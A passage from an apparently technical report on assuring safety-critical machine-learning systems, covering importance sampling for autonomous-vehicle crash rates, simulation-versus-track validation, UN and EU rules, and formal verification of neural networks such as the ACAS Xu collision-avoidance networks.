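Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in 5% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 5 per million encounters, so ordinary simulation would need 10 million runs to produce about 50 crashes. Now suppose the tester puts a cut-in into half the runs and gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 crashes now take only 2,000 runs, 5,000 times fewer, because about 1,000 of those runs include a cut-in. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again 5 per million.

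This works only if the tester has correctly guessed which situations are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected fault also makes the car crash in one of every 100,000 encounters *without* a cut-in. Its true crash rate is then 15 per million. The test includes only about 1,000 runs without a cut-in, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays at 5 per million. In the other 1% of tests, a single such crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1,000 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every team that ran the test once would get a third of the true rate.

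### Tests a thousand times shorter

Real traffic involves far too many possible manoeuvres for a tester to choose by hand which ones to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose. Most of the simulated cars drive normally, but at selected moments the network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The network learned almost nothing from the over 99% of simulated moments that involve no danger, so the researchers removed those moments from its training data.

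On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about one run in 300 in the altered traffic, compared with one in 6 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Ordinary simulation took 190 million runs to estimate the rate to within 30%, while the new method took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For other highway layouts and trip lengths, the new method took about 940 to 2,300 times fewer runs.

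The researchers also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that normal traffic would have required over 20 million runs on each track.

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that its results agree on average with simulation of normal traffic. The weights therefore correct for the added danger but not for errors in the model of normal traffic. The study also varied only the roads and the movements of other vehicles, so its crash rates do not cover bad weather.

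In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a fuller procedure, with separate tests for the two tasks, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The competency test, modelled on a driving test, puts the car through set situations at several levels of difficulty, and the car fails a situation if it collides even once. The researchers don't calculate a crash rate from this test, because its cases don't occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. They estimate the crash rate in the other test, using importance sampling in a simulated town.

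The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applied both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 situations. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where they crossed elsewhere. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

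These results don't measure how well Autoware detects pedestrians, because Liu and colleagues bypassed its perception and gave the software the true position of every road user. The crash rate would probably be higher with real cameras and laser scanners.

The evidence for the simulated traffic is also weaker than it looks. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but Liu and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted how often those drivers make mistakes so that the frequencies of different crash types would match real ones. A more demanding check would compare the simulator with crash records from a town whose data were not used in the adjustment.

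### Do simulated verdicts hold on a test track?

Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests with a real car (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated one scene 1,294 times, in which the car turned right while a pedestrian hesitated partway across the road. The runs varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The test required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, and 2% of the simulated runs failed.

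They then chose seven of these cases and ran them on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track tests confirmed simulation's unsafe verdict in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), including one collision, and its safe verdict in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Simulation was good at finding cases worth staging on the track. Eight people spent half a day setting up the track and the other half on about 25 runs, so choosing cases at random would have wasted most of their time.

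The safe verdicts are weaker evidence than 93.3% suggests. With one failure in 15 runs, the exact 95% upper limit on how often a "safe" case turns out unsafe is 28%. Even a small share of wrong safe verdicts can outweigh everything that simulation finds, because nearly all simulated cases are safe. If the track percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, almost 8% of them would be unsafe in reality, about four times the simulated figure. (This probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers deliberately picked most of their safe cases from near the boundary.)

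Results on the track also varied a lot. In five runs of one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues repeated the simulations of four track runs using the conditions measured on the track. The simulated car still followed a noticeably different path. It turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

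A simulation and a physical test can also produce the same verdict for different reasons. In the collision, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, whereas most of the other unsafe runs happened because the planner kept switching between yielding and going ahead. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian because of its planner and the real car hits one because of its detector, the verdicts match but the simulator has not predicted the real failure.

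Most of the search for failures can run in low-fidelity simulators, which need less computation. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) proposes a search that starts in a crude simulator, moves to more faithful ones as it learns, and discards any failure that cannot happen in the most faithful one. The paper tests the method on a toy problem, a grid of 16 squares on which the crude simulator did not model the effect of puddles. Checking failures in the most faithful simulator removes false alarms. It does less to find failures that the crude simulator cannot produce, although the method also passes what it learns from the better simulator back to the crude one.

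### Simulated people and learned simulators

A simulated crash is informative only if the people in it behave plausibly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that existing methods can produce drivers who stay aggressive throughout, never brake in an emergency, or move in physically implausible ways. A car that fails against such a driver may still be safe among real ones. The paper's simulator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

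*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns normal and risky behaviour separately, because real crash records are scarce. Simulated road users can then change gradually from one to the other. The paper reports more varied scenarios than earlier methods produced. Varied scenarios help testers search for failures, but estimating how often failures happen also requires each behaviour to occur as often in simulation as it does in reality.

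Some newer simulators are world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, often as video, given what the car does. They could in principle combine the realism of replay with a closed loop, because they can generate the view from a car that brakes later than the recorded one did. Liu and colleagues see potential in world models for simulating realistic sensor data and long stretches of human driving, but say that closing the gap with reality needs more research.

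A world model is harder to validate than a conventional simulator because it may have no explicit formula, such as one for braking distance, that an engineer can check. A distant pedestrian could disappear from one generated image to the next, and the detector would then be correct to report nobody. Unless the engineers specify the layout of the scene, they may also have no record of where the pedestrians should be, so somebody has to label the generated images.

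The overlap in training data worries me less for ordinary scenes than for rare ones.

If the detector and the world model were trained on the same recordings, both may have been trained without examples of anyone dressed like the road worker whom SMIRK's safety cage rejected. The simulated tests would then not include such a person.

A team can check for these problems using real encounters held out of the world model's training. It has the model regenerate each encounter, runs the detector on the real and regenerated versions, and compares the errors pair by pair. The detector should miss the same people in both versions, which isn't guaranteed by images that look realistic to a person.

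### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They are expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The two sets of rules are a UN Regulation (number 185 in the final draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a Global Technical Regulation. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States among the markets that have endorsed the technical regulation.

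Neither a simulator nor a test track is enough on its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, states that manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing, document a safety case, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. Xinhua reports that the testing must be "credible".

The EU's own regulation on fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, dates from 2022 and spells out what credibility means for simulation. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to assess five properties of it:

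| Property | Question for the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation model, and what are the risks of relying on it? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real measurements? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this system and its operational design domain (ODD)? |

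The assessment also covers the uncertainty that remains after the comparison with real measurements. This approach is sensible because a simulator can be accurate for braking and useless for fog, a difference that a single certificate of quality would hide. But the manufacturer and the authority must rely heavily on their own judgement to decide how closely the simulator has to match the measurements. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than as proof that the technology is safe.

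### When the substitution is justified

A simple inequality shows how much physical testing a simulator can replace:

$$\Pr(\text{real failure})\le\Pr(\text{simulated failure})+\Pr(\text{simulated pass and real failure})$$

More simulation makes the estimate of the first term on the right more precise, but doesn't improve the estimate of the second. To bound the second term directly, a team has to run a random sample of encounters both in simulation and physically. By the formula for failure-free trials, 300 pairs without a wrong pass put an upper bound of about 1% on it. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 pairs. At 25 track runs a day, this would take about 33 years, and the team would no longer need the simulator because it would have tested the real system 300,000 times.

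Simulation can therefore support a claim of a very low failure rate only if the team has other reasons to trust the simulation. The best reason is that a few well-understood quantities determine the outcome and engineers can check each one separately. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this. The system's inputs are mostly distances, altitudes and speeds, the laws of motion are known, and engineers can measure sensor noise and pilots' response times in real flights. One evaluation of ACAS X that Lee and colleagues cite used 75 million simulated encounters, which no flight-test programme could match.

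A camera-based detector is at the other extreme because its output depends on millions of pixel values, and nobody knows in advance which details of a simulated coat or wet road will matter. Even if simulation matches reality for one detector, it may not for the next version. On SPEED+, two networks trained on the same renderings lost very different amounts of accuracy when tested on the same laboratory photographs.

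Before accepting simulated results in place of physical ones, a reviewer should expect the team to show that:

- the simulator includes every known cause of failure that the objective concerns;
- physical tests in the same ODD gave the same verdicts for the same reasons, including in cases close to the threshold;
- the frequencies behind any estimated rate come from real use;
- the claimed failure rate includes an allowance for wrong passes.

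Some conditions will fail these checks for years. Few simulators model a lens that gets dirtier over a winter, and a simulator contains a carnival costume only if someone added it or it appeared in the training data. Pedestrians may also learn to step out in front of automated cars because they expect the cars to stop, and records of human-driven traffic would not show this behavior.

Engineers need much less trust in a simulator to act on a simulated failure than to accept a simulated pass, because they can try to reproduce the failure on a track within a day. The track test will reveal either a real fault or an error in the simulator.

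In the earlier risk budget for the pedestrian crossing, simulation is a reasonable way to estimate the chance that the car hits a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, since this depends mainly on speeds, distances and where people walk. Real observations would still have to supply how often pedestrians jump out of the way. Simulation is a poor way to estimate how often the detector misses someone, because that depends on how real people look to a real camera.

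## Proving properties of a network on its own

A proof can show that a network has a property for every input in a set, including inputs nobody thought to test, so it needs no sample size or operational profile. However, somebody has to specify the set and the property exactly, and a computer has to be able to finish the proof.

A program called a verifier takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to prove that

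$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

For a collision-avoidance network, $X$ could contain every encounter with a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, and $Y$ every output that advises a sharp right turn. The verifier may prove that every input in $X$ produces an output in $Y$, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, because an answer of "unknown" only wastes time. An unsound verifier is much worse in a safety case, because its false proofs look the same as its valid ones.

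### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network computes $y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1.5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each term separately. $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It adds two maxima that cannot occur together, since the first term reaches 1 only at $x=1$ and the second only at $x=-1$.

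Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

Splitting takes a lot of computation in a large network, so modern verifiers start with better bounds. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. When the two lines are added, $x$ cancels out, which gives $y\le 1$ without a split. This method, called linear bound propagation, finds a line above and a line below each neuron's output and carries them through the layers until it has bounds on the network's output in terms of its inputs. Unlike intervals, the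 lines preserve the dependence of both terms on the same $x$.

Lines alone are sometimes too loose. Consider $y=\text{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ on the same inputs. Its true maximum is 1, and the property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1.1. The line above the first term is $0.75(x+1)$. The second term is subtracted, so it needs a line below it, and $\alpha(x-0.5)$ works for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

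$$y\le 0.75(x+1)-\alpha(x-0.5)$$

With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, this proves only that $y$ is at most 1.5. The best choice, $\alpha=0.75$, lowers the bound to 1.125, which is still slightly too high.

The verifier therefore splits at $x=-0.5$, where the first neuron switches on. Below that point, both terms are zero. Above it, the first term is exactly $x+0.5$, and choosing $\alpha=1$ gives $y\le(x+0.5)-(x-0.5)=1$, so the property holds on both pieces.

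Branch and bound repeats this procedure. It calculates a bound for each piece, discards the pieces where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α in its name refers to slopes like the one above, which it tunes automatically, and the β refers to its method for using the information from each split to calculate the bounds. It processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

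In the worst case, every neuron that can switch on or off doubles the number of pieces, giving about $10^{90}$ pieces for 300 neurons. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small piece. The difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. For example, a program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can switch, which makes it harder to verify even though it still computes the same function.

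### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research grew up around one example. ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns as well as climbs and descents. Its advice comes from a table that is too big for the computers in most aircraft. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the table for turns takes up more than 2 GB even after engineers thinned it out about 180-fold, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. (Christensen also led the work on deriving an ODD from recordings.)

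Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights, so all 45 fit into less than 3 MB. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

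The researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, including:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- If it is straight ahead and coming closer, the advice is not "clear of conflict".
- If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn.
- If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn.

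In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, and tested it on these properties. It extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

Checking the same properties is now routine. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 problems, and the verifiers found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is not necessarily dangerous. For example, one of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never have the *worst* score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and a violation produces a needless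 order to turn.

The properties describe only selected situations, so even with 186 problems solved, most of the networks' behaviour remains unexamined. Each property also concerns one piece of advice at a time, so proving it doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision.

### How good the current tools are

The 116-second limit comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, which has a total time limit of six hours. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores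 100, and the others get a proportion of that.

Seven tools competed in 2025 on 16 regular benchmarks and nine additional ones. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. Some controlled aircraft, drones or power grids, and others classified images, sentences or malware. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 out of 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

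The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately basic entry, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

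The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved in some of the benchmarks. The exact problems can differ between years.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
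| Small images, simple networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| Small colour images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs seems to matter more than the number of weights. In the third row, the largest network has 68 million weights but only five inputs that vary, and the tool solved nearly everything. It did worse on much smaller networks whose inputs were thousands of pixels.

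### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a new tool, had 955, mainly because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

Some entries don't attempt a proof. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. On the sentence-classification benchmark in 2025, SobolBox reported that 795 of 1,080 properties held. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 held, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers must have been wrong. The official scoring penalised it for only 21 wrong answers.

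Another entry, NNV, topped the 2025 benchmark of small colour images by reporting that 190 of 200 properties held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools' results conflicted on at least 19 properties. NNV's toolkit includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. In a second official count, which used a slightly looser test for counterexamples, NNV had 19 wrong answers and SobolBox had 437.

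VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains on average from any guess that is more than 93.75% likely to be right. That is tolerable in a competition, but a team that submits a proof to a regulator needs better evidence that the verifier is sound. The team could run two independently written verifiers, or test its verifier on problems with known answers. VNN-COMP includes two such benchmarks, one of which has counterexamples placed where ordinary searches tend to miss them. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check.

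### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model networks in exact arithmetic, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

This affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the organisers' computer. Allowing a small tolerance to fix this would change the problem. If a network's highest possible output is exactly 1.5, the property "at most 1.5" is true, but a tolerance would let a tool submit that output as a violation. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output earns points but can't be used to declare another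 tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the organisers' computer also rounds.

For an aircraft, the proof has to apply to the network as it runs on board. A team can prove a stricter limit than it needs, such as 1.4 when the requirement is 1.5, and show that rounding on the aircraft's computer always changes the output by less than 0.1. Some verifiers can also include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors, but its developers don't claim that it does so on graphics processors.

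### Checking every case instead

If a network has few enough possible inputs, a computer can try them all. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, called HCAS (for turns) and VCAS (for climbs and descents). For both, a table gives the correct advice in every listed situation, so the table is a complete specification. The result is a "safety net", built and used as follows:

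1. Train networks on the whole table.
2. Run them on every situation in the table.
3. Store each situation that they get wrong, with the correct advice, in a small table of exceptions.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest listed one and look for it among the exceptions. If it isn't there, use the network's advice.

The combined system is right in every listed situation, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list of exceptions. The usual rule that developers must not see the test data doesn't apply, because there are no unseen cases. The team trained and tested the networks on the same data and wanted them to memorise it. Within the table, the generalisation gap that EASA asks applicants to quantify is zero.

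| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

One lookup in VCAS takes about 46 microseconds on a desktop processor, so checking all 36.5 million situations would take less than half an hour. Statistical tests of a pedestrian detector cannot cover every possible situation in this way.

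The claimed saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller systems. A plain list with one byte of advice per situation would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net for each system. They estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing two pieces of advice per byte would also shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB. The experiment is good evidence for the method of assurance, but a memory saving would have to be shown on the full ACAS X tables, which have up to about 1.2 billion situations for each value of the previous advice and similar conditions.

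### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely in exactly one of the listed situations. HCAS lists 41 directions for the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the true direction can differ from the nearest listed one by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, a 4.5-degree difference puts the other aircraft almost 1,600 feet from the position the system uses, over three times the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision.

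The safety net first rounds every situation to the nearest one listed in the table, so the team has checked every input its network can receive. The table's advice for that listed situation may still be wrong for the real one. This problem comes from the table and the spacing of its grid, and would exist without a neural network. The original tables reduce it by interpolating, which means blending the scores of neighbouring situations. The safety net doesn't interpolate, so its advice between grid points can differ from theirs.

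If the team fed the exact situation to the network instead, checking the grid points would guarantee nothing about the network's output between them. For example, the network $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ outputs 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$, but 0.5 at $x=0.5$. Someone who checked only the two ends could wrongly conclude that the output is always 0.

Formal verification can close this gap. An earlier 2021 safety net for ACAS Xu divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table everywhere in each box. Boxes without a proof went into the exceptions. This safety net covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to conflict. Christensen and colleagues cover more situations, but only at individual points, and leave whole regions for later work.

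### When this can replace testing

Exhaustive checking requires few inputs and a known correct answer for each. Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser meets at least the second requirement, because the algorithm it replaces can supply the answers. Three million trials without an error would support a limit of one error in a million, provided that the inputs were drawn as they occur in real use. A computer that compared the adviser with the algorithm 1,000 times a second would finish those trials in 50 minutes. A pedestrian detector's developers would have to find and label 3 million encounters for the same test.

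The FAA has approved an issue paper (a document that settles how an applicant can meet the rules in a novel case) for this adviser, and it applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe test results as the evidence of performance and don't mention formal proof or exhaustive checking. Collins and the FAA chose this Level D function because little could go wrong. The approval is therefore a precedent for low-criticality functions but doesn't show what evidence the FAA would want for a collision-avoidance network.

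Proofs can also help where nobody knows the exact answer, such as how many hours a worn bearing has left. Collins contributed the benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Engineers can require that the estimate move in the right direction as signs of wear increase and stay within a plausible range for given sensor readings. Several verifiers settled all 62 of these problems in both years. Such a proof rules out one kind of absurd behaviour, but the team still has to test whether the estimates are accurate.

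### Small changes to an image are not weather

For image networks, the most common property is local robustness. The verifier takes one test image and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. The proof applies only to that image, so a team that wants a failure rate still needs a representative sample of images and still faces the problems of sample size and independence.

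The input changes covered by these proofs are also tiny. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. On small colour images in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% correctly, but was both correct and provably robust on only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. With a limit of 8 steps, about 3% of the brightness range, a network trained for that limit classified 57.2% correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 35.5%, which is too low for use in a car.

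Rain on a lens changes some pixels by far more than 3% and leaves others alone. A property that allowed every pixel to change that much would include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared, so no network could satisfy it. The National Academies committee makes the same point about weather in general, and considers proofs of robustness to weather more relevant to safety than proofs about small pixel changes. Even slight camera movement is hard to handle. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers it, but some of its proofs allow a shift of only a hundredth of a millimetre.

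### Large perception models

Complete verifiers are still far from handling the networks that modern cars use. The competition's object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of the 2016 detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller backbone and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is also weak, because it requires only that at least one box still identify the right object after small changes to the image. The competition's vision transformers, which belong to the family behind many current perception models, have only about 70,000 weights and classify roughly 60% of images correctly.

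Some properties in the benchmark with 138 million weights are easier to prove, despite the network's size, because they let only a single pixel change. Most units in the network then stay on or stay off, which leaves few cases to check separately. Proofs get much harder when all 150,528 input values can vary.

In 2025 the National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models and saw no feasible way to extend existing methods to large foundation models. The committee drew on the 2023 competition. The tools have since improved, as the results for small colour images show, but the benchmark networks have hardly grown.

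### Does verification have to take exponential time?

Katz and colleagues also proved in 2017 that, when verifying a ReLU network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Running the network once is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable gets a penalty, $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The verifier must then prove that the sum of all the clause neurons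 and penalties is always above zero. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof means that no solution exists. VNN-COMP uses 100 puzzles encoded in a similar way, half of them solvable, to test whether verifiers are sound.

Many researchers went further and argued that the worst cases must take exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT itself needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so their argument has lost its support.

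Verification is still NP-complete, and no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Today's branch-and-bound tools can need exponentially many splits. The new algorithm for 3-SAT won't necessarily speed them up, since translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT could take a great many variables per neuron. But it is no longer justified to tell a regulator that large networks are mathematically unverifiable in principle.

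### Proofs about code and proofs about networks

AI has also made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. Anthropic (2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Similar proofs could show, for instance, that the code running a network never reads the wrong part of memory and that it performs the multiplications and additions in the stated order.

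A proof about the code that runs a network would apply equally to a good pedestrian detector and a useless one, since both can use the same code. Proving that a detector finds pedestrians would first require a formal definition of which images contain a pedestrian, which easier proofs don't provide.

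## Proofs about the whole system and about camera-based modules

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover one piece of advice at a time, but whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice. The system gives fresh advice every second, the aircraft takes time to turn, and new advice can switch the system to a different network.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters under assumptions chosen to favour the system. The other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows all advice immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A system that fails under these assumptions is unlikely to be safe with real sensors and pilots.

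Their method starts from the collisions:

1. Take every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide these states into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, latest advice and whether the vertical separation was changing.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The latest advice fixes the turn, so this calculation is exact.
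3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the networks would have given that advice.
4. Go back another second and repeat.

If no states are left, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding.

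The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but that is already too late. In a more worrying failure, the intruder comes from behind while the protected aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the networks' advice turns the aircraft back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch happens as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, which makes the angle that the network receives jump from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

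The earlier network properties could not have exposed these failures. For example, the property about an intruder straight ahead only rules out "clear of conflict", so it permits a turn that leads to a collision. The jump in angle matters only when someone compares the advice from one second to the next.

Random simulation was much worse at finding collisions than the backward search. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. Across all 300 million simulations, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964. Developers also tend to judge collision avoidance by comparing the number of collisions with and without the system, but Bak and Tran point out that a good overall result can hide collisions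 that the system itself causes.

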